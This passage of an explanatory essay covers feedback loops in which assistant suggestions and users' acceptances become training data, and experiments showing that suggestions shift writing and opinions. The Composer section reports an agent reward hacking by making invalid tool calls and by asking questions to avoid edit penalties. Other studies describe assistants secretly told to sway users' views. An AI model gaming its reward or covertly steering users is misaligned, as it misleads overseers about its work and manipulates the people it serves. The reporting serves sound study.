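# Feedback loops when assistant suggestions shape the text and code later used for training

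## From suggestion to artifact to training data

Coding and writing assistants propose text while a person works on a document. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests lines of code inside a programmer's editor, and similar tools finish sentences in emails and reports. Each runs on a language model, a program that predicts which text is likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a large collection of examples.

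People used to write nearly all of those examples without such help. Now they accept suggestions, and developers train later models on the resulting documents or on records of people's choices. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its own input. The concern is that a small habit of one model, such as a phrase it uses often or an outdated way of calling a piece of software, could return in the training data looking like a human preference, and then grow. Whether it grows or fades depends on what people do with suggestions and how their work gets back to a model.

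### A suggestion and what the user does with it

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that reads a settings file. She types the function's name and pauses. The editor sends the code around her cursor to the model, then shows two lines of grey "ghost text" that would open the file and return its contents. Newer assistants can suggest changes farther from the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes extending Copilot's proposals from nearby lines to any place in the file. Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, may change several files before the person looks at any of them. All of these count as "suggestions", meaning text or code that an assistant offers at a point in a document and that the user can accept, edit or ignore.

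When the programmer presses Tab, she accepts the suggestion, and the grey text becomes ordinary text in her file. Pressing Escape rejects it. Some editors also let her accept one word at a time, according to a GitHub guide to Copilot, and she can edit whatever she accepts, for example by renaming a variable or deleting a comment. The acceptance rate, which is the share of shown suggestions that users accept, does not reflect these later edits. A suggestion that she accepts and then deletes counts the same as one she keeps.

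When a programmer finishes working with an assistant, the resulting file is an artifact, meaning the final document or code, regardless of who wrote each part. An ordinary source file doesn't mark which characters came from the model, but the assistant's provider may have a log of the suggestions the programmer saw and what she did with them. The file and the log can each end up in a later model's training data, by different routes.

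### What each stage of training takes as input

Developers build large models in stages that need different kinds of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard description of these stages.

Developers pretrain a language model on documents, mostly from the internet, after filtering them and removing duplicates. The model learns to predict the next piece of each text. The documents carry no quality labels, so whatever is common in the collection tends to become likely in the output.

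Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples of the developer's intended task. For a coding assistant, one example might pair an unfinished file with the lines that belong at the cursor, and training adjusts the model until it tends to produce those lines.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a reward or penalty for it, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. The reward or penalty can come from a paid rater, an automatic check such as whether the code runs, or a user's actions. Reinforcement learning can therefore pull a model toward outputs that earn rewards even if people rarely write them, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning pull it toward what the training examples contain.

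Retraining means fitting a new model to data gathered while an earlier model was in use, and then deploying the new one. An assistant can also adapt without any change to its parameters, for example by picking up a programmer's naming style from the open file or keeping notes about her between sessions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between adapting within the current context, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the parameters. Ordinarily, one user's actions affect the suggestions strangers see only if the parameters change.

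### The label route and the corpus route

When a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, that acceptance goes back to the provider by the label route, which carries acceptances, rejections and edits for use as rewards or training targets. The log records the code around the cursor, the suggestion and the programmer's response. The provider can use an acceptance as a reward in reinforcement learning, or the programmer's corrected version as an example for fine-tuning. In March 2026 GitHub announced that it would train on individual Copilot users' interactions unless they opted out. The data it may collect include accepted and modified outputs, the code around the cursor and thumbs-up ratings.

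This route is private, so outside researchers have no public log to inspect. GitHub may share the data with its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. The route can also be fast, because fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can update a model without repeating the pretraining. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company behind the code editor Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next step. Providers that gather feedback in larger batches take weeks or longer.

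The file itself returns by the corpus route, in which AI developers collect published artifacts from the web or public repositories (online stores for projects' code) and train later models on them. If the programmer uploads her file to a public repository, a developer's software may copy it along with millions of others, and if it passes the filters, it joins the pretraining data. The AI company Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026. The list also includes synthetic data that other models generated. This is model output too, but the developer knowingly chooses to train on it, and it doesn't pass through a user first.

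The corpus route is slow. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as the end of its training data and June 9, 2026 as its release date. A file published in January therefore could not affect that model's suggestions for more than four months, and a file published in February could only affect a later model. Anthropic will keep the model available until at least June 2027, so the January files continue to affect its suggestions long after programmers have replaced them. Each new collection can also include old repositories. Any developer who gathers public code, including competitors of the company whose assistant helped write the programmer's file, may collect that file. Habits can therefore spread from one company's model to another's without either company agreeing to it or knowing about it.

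The two traces also leave out different things. A log of acceptances records refusals and identifies the model's part in the text, but an acceptance alone is little evidence of whether the code worked a month later. A published file is better evidence of that, but it omits the refusals and doesn't identify the model's part. GitHub engineers had this problem when they first tried to use pull requests, the bundles of finished changes that programmers submit for review, to train a model that suggests edits. The pull requests contained the final code without the intermediate and abandoned edits, and included almost no cases in which the right move was to leave the code alone.

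The routes can overlap. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub trained Copilot's code-completion model on nearly 10 million repositories of public and internal code before fine-tuning it and applying reinforcement learning. An assistant that uses both routes could train on the same lines twice, once as an accepted suggestion and once as part of a published file. Unpublished code can also enter the training data. GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", but it may train on code that Copilot processes while a programmer works in one, unless she has opted out or is covered by an exemption, such as the one for business accounts.

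### Influence, copying and compounding

Discussions of the loop tend to run together three effects that need different evidence.

Influence means that suggestions change what people write. To show it, researchers have to compare people who write with an assistant to similar people who write without one, preferably with random assignment. A rise in "AI-sounding" words across the web is weaker evidence, because language also changes for other reasons and some of the text may have had no human writer. A more precise experiment gives two groups suggestions that lean in different directions and checks whether their artifacts diverge. This separates the effect of a particular leaning from the effect of having any help.

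People may change what they like as well as what they write. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, point out that earlier theory about retraining on user-selected output mostly treated users' preferences as fixed. The log entry is the same whether a programmer accepts a pattern because it is convenient or because they have come to prefer it.

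Copying means that training reproduces what people wrote. The natural test is to train two models on datasets that differ only in how often some feature occurs, and see whether their outputs differ accordingly. For a real product, the first question is whether the affected text got into the training data at all. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes this condition in its definition, under which a decision influenced by a model forms a loop only if developers use the outcome when they retrain, for instance as training or validation data. A private letter has no effect on later models if no developer collects it, however strongly an assistant shaped it.

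Even if suggestions influence writers and later models copy the results, the change may not compound, meaning grow with each round. Suppose that unaided writers open 10 emails in 100 with a certain phrase, and that an assistant's suggestions raise this to 12. A later model that copies those emails faithfully will use the phrase about 12 times in 100. The next group of writers might stay at 12, rise to 13 and stop, or keep climbing. Finding out requires either observing several real rounds or measuring how writers respond to each level of suggestion.

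Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, compared single and repeated training in a simulation of recommender systems, the programs that pick videos or products for a user. In one arm, they trained each recommender once and observed simulated users' responses for 50 steps. In the other, they retrained it on all the data so far at every step for 90 steps. Comparing the arms is a way to examine what repeated cycles add to a single one, though simulated users can respond only as their designers specify.

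Most research on language models does not use such designs. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* that research on how people come to rely on AI and research on models that train on model output usually proceed separately. An experiment on model collapse, the loss of rare content and eventually of quality in models trained repeatedly on model output, can run for many rounds without human writers. A study of one writing session includes writers but no retraining, so neither kind of study tests the whole loop.

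### Earlier warnings about feedback loops

The underlying problem predates computers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted. This effect can make a prediction more or less accurate. A site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently makes a click more likely, whereas a service that predicts an empty road draws drivers to it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. Machine learning developed mostly without this debate, on the assumption that the source of the data does not react to the model. Work on performative prediction, which studies models whose deployment changes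 the data they are meant to predict, dropped that assumption only in 2020.

Engineers had met the problem in working systems before then. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) warned that live models often end up influencing their own behaviour if they update over time. It distinguished direct loops, in which a model affects the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, a bug in one investment company's stock-market model can change the trading of another company's model. The label route is close to a direct loop, while the corpus route is largely a hidden one, since one company's assistant can alter public code that another company later collects. The paper added that loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when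 models update infrequently, which describes the corpus route well. For direct loops, it proposed adding some randomness to what the model does or keeping part of the data out of its influence.

Recommender systems are the most familiar case. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a cycle that can become self-reinforcing, in which the system collects users' choices, learns from them, and serves recommendations that affect the next choices. Chaney and colleagues saw the central difficulty as telling which choices came from a user's own preferences and which from the recommendations. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) brought the term "hidden feedback loop" to this field. Research continues, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models users who sometimes follow the system and sometimes choose for themselves between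 rounds of retraining. Unlike these recommenders, which select among existing items, an assistant writes part of the new item, which may itself become training data.

Google researchers had already worried about training a translation model on its own online translations, and had started watermarking its output with a hidden statistical mark so that they could recognise it later. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) cite that work and model the problem as a repeated process. In their example, some users post photos tagged by a model, others tag their photos by hand, and the developer later collects all the tagged photos and retrains the model. Each round adds human-labelled and model-labelled examples to all the earlier data. For simplicity, Taori and Hashimoto assume that the tagger doesn't affect which photos people take. That assumption is harder to defend for a writing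 assistant, because an accepted sentence becomes context for what both the writer and the model write next.

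## How acceptances and edits become training signals

A log of accepted and rejected suggestions affects a model only after the provider converts it into a form that training can use. By their own accounts, Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, Tencent treats the code a programmer ends up with as the correct answer, and GitHub has used acceptance rates to choose between models that it trained in other ways.

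### Acceptance as a reward

Cursor Tab, the suggestion feature in Cursor's editor, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. At many of those moments, the code gives too little indication of what the programmer will do next, so it is best to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate filter for this. According to Jackson and colleagues, the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score, probably an estimate of the chance of acceptance, fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the suggestion model itself to learn when to make no suggestion, and in 2025 it described using a reward to train the model to do this.

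In the company's simplified example, the aim is to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An acceptance earns 0.75, a rejection earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and stay silent below it. For a different threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions.

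The same formula affects which suggestion the model makes. Above the threshold, the reward keeps rising with p: a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance earns 0.05 on average, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.65. Training therefore favours the suggestion that programmers are most likely to accept, which may not be the most useful. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested this with a model they had trained on Copilot logs to predict acceptance. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the model rank the resulting pieces. When the prompt already included some of the solution's code, the top-ranked piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, the smallest unit of text a language model produces. Short pieces are safer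 because a first line is more likely to be right than a whole function. Copilot may also have shown mostly short suggestions, which would explain part of the bias. A reward that accounts for size, as Cursor's does, could counteract it.

Cursor trains its suggestion model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model varies its suggestions at random and learns from how users respond. The method needs responses to the current version of the model, not earlier ones, so Cursor built a cycle of only 1.5 to 2 hours for releasing a new version and collecting data on it.

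The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which suggests that the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

### Rewards for an agent's work

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands in response to written instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended live training to it, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The live training supplements much larger training in simulated coding environments. For example, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor further pretrained an open model, Kimi K2.5, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the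 Cursor editor. Cursor added the live stage because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model's parameters and checks the new version on a set of tests before releasing it.

Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These changes are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Still, whether an edit stays in the codebase is more informative than the acceptance rate, which doesn't account for later deletions.

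Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a good score, or avoids a bad one, without doing what the designers intended. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. In one case, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

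In the other, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never began to discourage them, and the rate of edits would have kept dropping steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation. A simulated test records a higher score, whereas real users object when the agent doesn't do the work they need, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. The argument is persuasive for failures that users notice but weaker for habits they tolerate, such as needlessly long comments, because they may not complain. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and it doesn't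 cover whether training could reward a model for changing what they want.

### The finished code as a target

A rejection shows that a suggestion was wrong, but not what the right one would have been. Tencent gets that information from the code that programmers eventually write. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for CodeBuddy, an assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud.

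Each time the assistant receives a request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. These two blocks serve as anchors around the gap where new code will go. The programmer may accept the suggestion, change it or type something else, and the system monitors the gap while she works there. When she moves to another file or changes one of the anchors, the system extracts whatever is then between them.

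Suppose the assistant suggests a line that opens a settings file. The programmer accepts it, adds the file's text encoding, and writes two more lines before moving on. All three lines are now between the anchors, which is more than she needed when the suggestion was requested. A second language model therefore trims the text to a piece she could have checked in a few seconds, perhaps just the corrected first line. Further automatic checks remove faulty code, passwords, and examples where it's unclear whether the assistant should have suggested anything. Tencent then fine-tunes the suggestion model to produce the trimmed text when given the same two anchors.

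Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code that came from the assistant rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with the Echo model, so the gain did not come only from learning the habits of Tencent's own engineers. The team reworked the extraction, trimming and filtering throughout the five months and trained mainly on a fixed set of 50,000 examples, so the rise inside the company isn't evidence that the loop improves itself with every round.

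If a programmer accepts a suggestion and leaves it unchanged, the text between the anchors is the model's own output, apart from any trimming. Fine-tuning on that text then makes the model more likely to repeat itself, though this is an inference from the method that Dong and colleagues don't discuss. In a made-up example, programmers working alone use two equally good ways of opening a file equally often, and the assistant always suggests the first. If 36 out of 100 accept it for convenience and the other 64 type their own code, split evenly between the two, the new training examples contain the first way 68 times and the second 32 times, which shows a preference that the programmers didn't have.

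Fine-tuning gives some protection against this, because text to which the model already assigns high probability changes its parameters only a little, while an unexpected correction changes them more. However, Echo down-samples edits with high perplexity, meaning those to which a language model assigns low probability, because they often come from unusual behaviour, such as pasting in a large block. A programmer who deliberately replaces the model's usual pattern with a rarer one can also produce high-perplexity text, so the filter may remove some of the evidence that users disagree with the model. This too is an inference, which Tencent could check by counting how many of the dropped edits had replaced a suggestion.

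Dong and colleagues have a good reply to the worry that a model in this loop learns only from itself. A correction shows exactly where the model went wrong and supplies something it lacked, such as a company's internal business rules, which may not appear on the public web. Programmers also have a strong reason to get the code right, since they are responsible for the result. Corrections do add new information, and learning from them is a plausible explanation for the improvement among outside users. But that information comes from edits and rejections, so as more suggestions are accepted unchanged, corrections probably become a smaller share of the data unless the provider adjusts the mixture. Dong and colleagues also caution that the code a programmer leaves behind can be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn as the correct answer.

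### Acceptance as a test between models

GitHub first tried to train Copilot's next-edit model, which suggests changes to existing code, on pull requests. When that failed, it recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and fine-tuned a model on them. A smaller, carefully chosen set of edits worked better than a larger one. GitHub then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards from another language model that graded each suggestion for correctness and for how easy the change was to read on screen. Engineers kept revising the grading criteria as they found new kinds of unhelpful edits.

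GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, tests them offline, has its own engineers and Microsoft's use them, and finally puts the most promising into A/B tests, which compare how often users accept suggestions, how often they hide them, and how long they wait. Over one summer, it tried nearly 30 candidates before finding one good enough to replace the model in use. Acceptances can therefore shape an assistant without entering the training data, because GitHub uses them to choose which models to keep.

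GitHub has since also started training on interaction data. It began with data from Microsoft employees, which it credits with higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. In March 2026 it announced that it would extend this to individual users on the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans from 24 April. GitHub may collect these users' responses to suggestions, prompts, comments and documentation, file names, repository structure and navigation within the repository. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, opting out ends collection from that point on. The policy excludes business accounts and enterprise-owned repositories. Students and teachers with free access to the Pro plan are also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

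GitHub did not say in its announcement which of these data will become rewards and which will become examples to imitate. The exclusions also mean that the people who supply the data differ from the people who use the product. A programmer at a large company may get suggestions that reflect the choices of hobbyists and freelancers, while her own rejections do not affect training.

### Suggestions that nobody saw

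A log can record responses only to suggestions that the user saw. If a model could have suggested three ways to open the settings file but showed only one, the log has no response to the other two. This is an instance of the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for judging a decision system come from the same system that one is trying to improve. For example, a bank finds out whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them.

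*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on such data can fail badly even when the population never changes. Its example is abstract but easily adapted to the bank. Suppose every applicant would repay, 90% belong to one group and 10% to another, and the bank's model has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours the smaller group. If that number starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to the smaller group, and all of those borrowers repay. Retraining on these loans pushes the number to its maximum, whereas retraining on all applicants' outcomes would set it to zero.

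They built this example to show how large the error can get, so it isn't an estimate of what happens in practice. As a remedy, they propose assuming a near-worst case for the missing outcomes, within limits the bank has reason to believe. In their lending experiments, the results came close to those from training with complete information.

Coding assistants have one advantage over the bank: the provider can still see what the programmer types when the assistant stays silent, and Echo learns from that. But what she types shows only the option she chose, and she might have been just as happy with another. To find out, the provider would have to show her the alternative at least some of the time.

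*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that JetBrains, a company that makes programming editors, uses to decide when to request a suggestion and whether to show it. To train new versions without bias, JetBrains has to switch off the existing ones, since otherwise the log contains only suggestions that the old models let through. But users have a much worse experience without the models, so the company can collect only a limited amount of this data.

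### What a higher acceptance rate can mean

All three companies report success partly as a rise in acceptance, which can have several causes. The model may have become better at predicting what people want, it may be making fewer suggestions and leaving out the doubtful ones, or the users may have changed.

GitHub's figures for its next-edit model reflect both better predictions and fewer suggestions. Each row of the table compares a new release with the model in use at the time. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that they show relative changes and that both models had the same number of opportunities to suggest an edit.

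| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate, but it was the only one after which users accepted clearly more suggestions. After the May and November releases, the rate rose more than twice as much, but the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Those releases may still have been improvements, because users hid suggestions less often and had fewer to read. But ranking the three releases by acceptance rate alone would give the wrong order for how much of the model's output ends up in people's code.

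Hiding some suggestions can raise the acceptance rate without any change to the suggestions themselves. Mozannar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the 52.9% of suggestions that their model considered least promising. They estimated that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, but expected this to be an overestimate, and it does seem too high. For every 1,000 suggestions, users accepted 225. Hiding 529 would have removed 46 of those acceptances (8.7% of the hidden suggestions), leaving 179 out of 471, or 38%. The rate would still rise by more than two thirds, but the number of accepted suggestions would fall by about a fifth.

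In a live test at JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues added a filter that could only hide the assistant's suggestions. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from the assistant fell by 10% to 14%, but the groups were small and the fall was not statistically significant.

JetBrains also saw users adapt. In a larger test with about 3,500 people, the company set a model to block around 20% of requests for suggestions, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the difference to people changing how they worked with the assistant, which created new occasions for suggestions.

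Acceptance also depends on who the user is and what they are doing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and found that a programmer's past acceptance rate was among the best predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers, who accepted 12% of suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about new code to write, but 98% of those they put off thinking about until later. Some accepted code just to see it with syntax colouring, or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. A reward based on Tab presses would count all of these acceptances as successes. If people check suggestions less carefully as they get used to an assistant, its acceptance rate will rise even if the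 suggestions stay the same.

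## How suggestions change what people write

A record that someone accepted a suggestion doesn't show what they would have typed without it. Randomised experiments can estimate how much difference suggestions make.

### Word choice and opinions

Suggestions changed people's wording well before today's assistants. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, never showed any for another four, and showed them for the rest only when its model was fairly confident. The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. This test depends only on the finished caption, so they could apply it whether or not the writer had seen suggestions.

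Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions, 6.7 of them unpredictable, and 13.9 words with constant suggestions, about 5.6 of them unpredictable. The difference of 1.1 unpredictable words has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.6. Longer suggestions seem to have more effect. In a dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words did, and that phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positively.

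*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions could also change the position a writer takes. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Independent judges rated each sentence of the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is half a standard deviation.

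The writers' stated views moved too, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both assistants shifted the survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar changes in attitude on other subjects in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions that favoured testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. In the second, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically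 modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who saw biased suggestions shifted towards the position those suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

In all of these opinion experiments, the researchers told the assistant to take a side. So the results show that suggestions can influence people, but they don't measure how large the effect is in an ordinary product.

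### Whether writers become more alike

An assistant can make many writers' text more similar even when it has no instructions to take a side. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 argumentative essays on ten topics: 100 alone, 100 with GPT-3, and 100 with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the characters in the essays it helped with.

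Only InstructGPT made the essays measurably more alike, and the effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the main points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The difference between GPT-3 and writing alone was not statistically significant. Writers took about as much text from GPT-3 as from InstructGPT, so having help was not enough to make their essays more alike. InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied, and Padmakumar and He suspect that the training on human feedback was responsible.

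Suggestions from a more recent model, GPT-4o, also reduced the differences between writers from two countries. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 participants to see suggestions of up to ten words. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

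Suggestions moved the Indian writers further, bringing their essays 0.22 SD closer to those of unassisted Americans, while assisted Americans' essays came 0.12 SD closer to those of unassisted Indians. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions often described its religious context and worship rituals, whereas those with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Even in the leave email, which gave little occasion to mention food or festivals, a program that guessed the writer's country was right for 83% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. The similarity results are less certain than the reported statistics imply, because the tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent even though each essay belonged to many pairs.

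Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no such convergence. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students in a randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. An AI detector flagged 22 percentage points more of this group's text than of the control group's, but the average similarity between essays changed by only 0.003, from 0.788.

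The difference may have arisen because these students used a chat assistant, which doesn't put words at the cursor, and asked it to explain concepts more often than to draft text. Students with the same topic also had the same introductory reading. The essays in both groups closely resembled that reading, which may have left less room for the AI to make them more alike.

### Why the text changes

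A writer might accept a suggestion to save effort, or because it is better than what they had in mind. The suggestion might also displace an idea the writer was still forming, or act as an anchor, a first option that influences how the writer judges everything after it. The finished sentence can look the same in every case, so comparing final texts is not enough to tell these mechanisms apart.

Suggestions change what people write partly because accepting them saves effort. In the social media experiment, people who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38 on the opinion scale, while those who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. People chose their own pace, so the faster writers may have differed in other ways. The slower writers had plenty of time to write the required five sentences, but the assistant still affected them.

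Arnold and colleagues argue that saving effort can't be the whole explanation. People wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter, but if they had only wanted to save taps, those captions would have been the shortest. The researchers propose that suggestions sometimes made people skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis", tap it and never add the colour. Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where this could have happened. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the data, so it still needs its own test.

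In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where suggestions displaced whole ideas, rather than just leading writers to skip a word. They used opinionated assistants like those in the social media experiment, then replayed the writing sessions of 19 people and interviewed them about what they had been thinking. Many had begun judging suggestions before working out their own ideas, and then built on what the assistant proposed. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

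Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. However, the assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has typed, so it may have predicted topics the writer was already going to cover. The interviews make displacement more plausible, though they depend on 19 people's accounts of their own thinking.

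*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) varied who came up with the ideas for a story. People who had written better stories without AI did worse when they didn't do the ideation and outlining themselves than when they did. This fits the idea that writing suffers when AI displaces people's own ideas, but the experiment measured story quality, so it is only indirect evidence about whose ideas end up in the text.

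Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people were just learning from the assistant's arguments. In the standardised-testing experiment, one group read those arguments as a list and then wrote without autocomplete. Their opinions moved less than those of people who saw the arguments as suggestions while writing, so the information alone can't account for the full effect. Saved typing can't explain it either, because attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of the autocomplete group who accepted no suggested words, as Scientific American also reports. People who accept nothing are a self-selected group. In the social media experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, it would have made a shift towards the assistant harder to find.

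Padmakumar and He found no sign that suggestions influenced the text people typed themselves, which was as varied with InstructGPT as without it. One possible reason is that their writers pressed a key to request suggestions, whereas in the social media experiment suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused. People who ask for help only when they are stuck may have more chance to finish their own thoughts. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a writer's opinion can change without their sentences becoming less varied.

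Evidence for anchoring on the first suggestion is weaker. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the first food the assistant suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, and 3 of the 36 with suggestions did. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, but about the same share of Indians wrote about it with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity suggested. The first suggestion may have had some influence, but most people chose something else. A direct test would show everyone the same options in a random order, whereas these experiments varied whether people had an assistant or which view it favored.

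Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the assistant had merely corrected the Indian writers' English. The assistant reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both countries, so correction does not explain why the Indian essays moved further.

### The objection from short, paid tasks

People in these experiments had little at stake. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes of work, and Padmakumar and He told writers to request at least five suggestions per essay. Someone who will never see the text again has less reason to resist a suggestion than someone writing to a customer or maintaining their own code, so the experiments may overstate the effect of suggestions on everyday work. The larger effect among hurried writers supports this objection.

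The participants were not obviously more compliant than people at work, however. Those in the Indian and American experiment accepted 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, while programmers at Tencent accepted between 26% and 36%. This comparison is only a rough check because assistants differ in how often they interrupt. Contractor and Reyes did reward students for performance and found no convergence, but their study differed in too many other ways to attribute that result to the incentives. A single session also can't show the effects of repeated use, which could strengthen the influence or teach people to ignore the suggestions.

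### After the assistant is switched off

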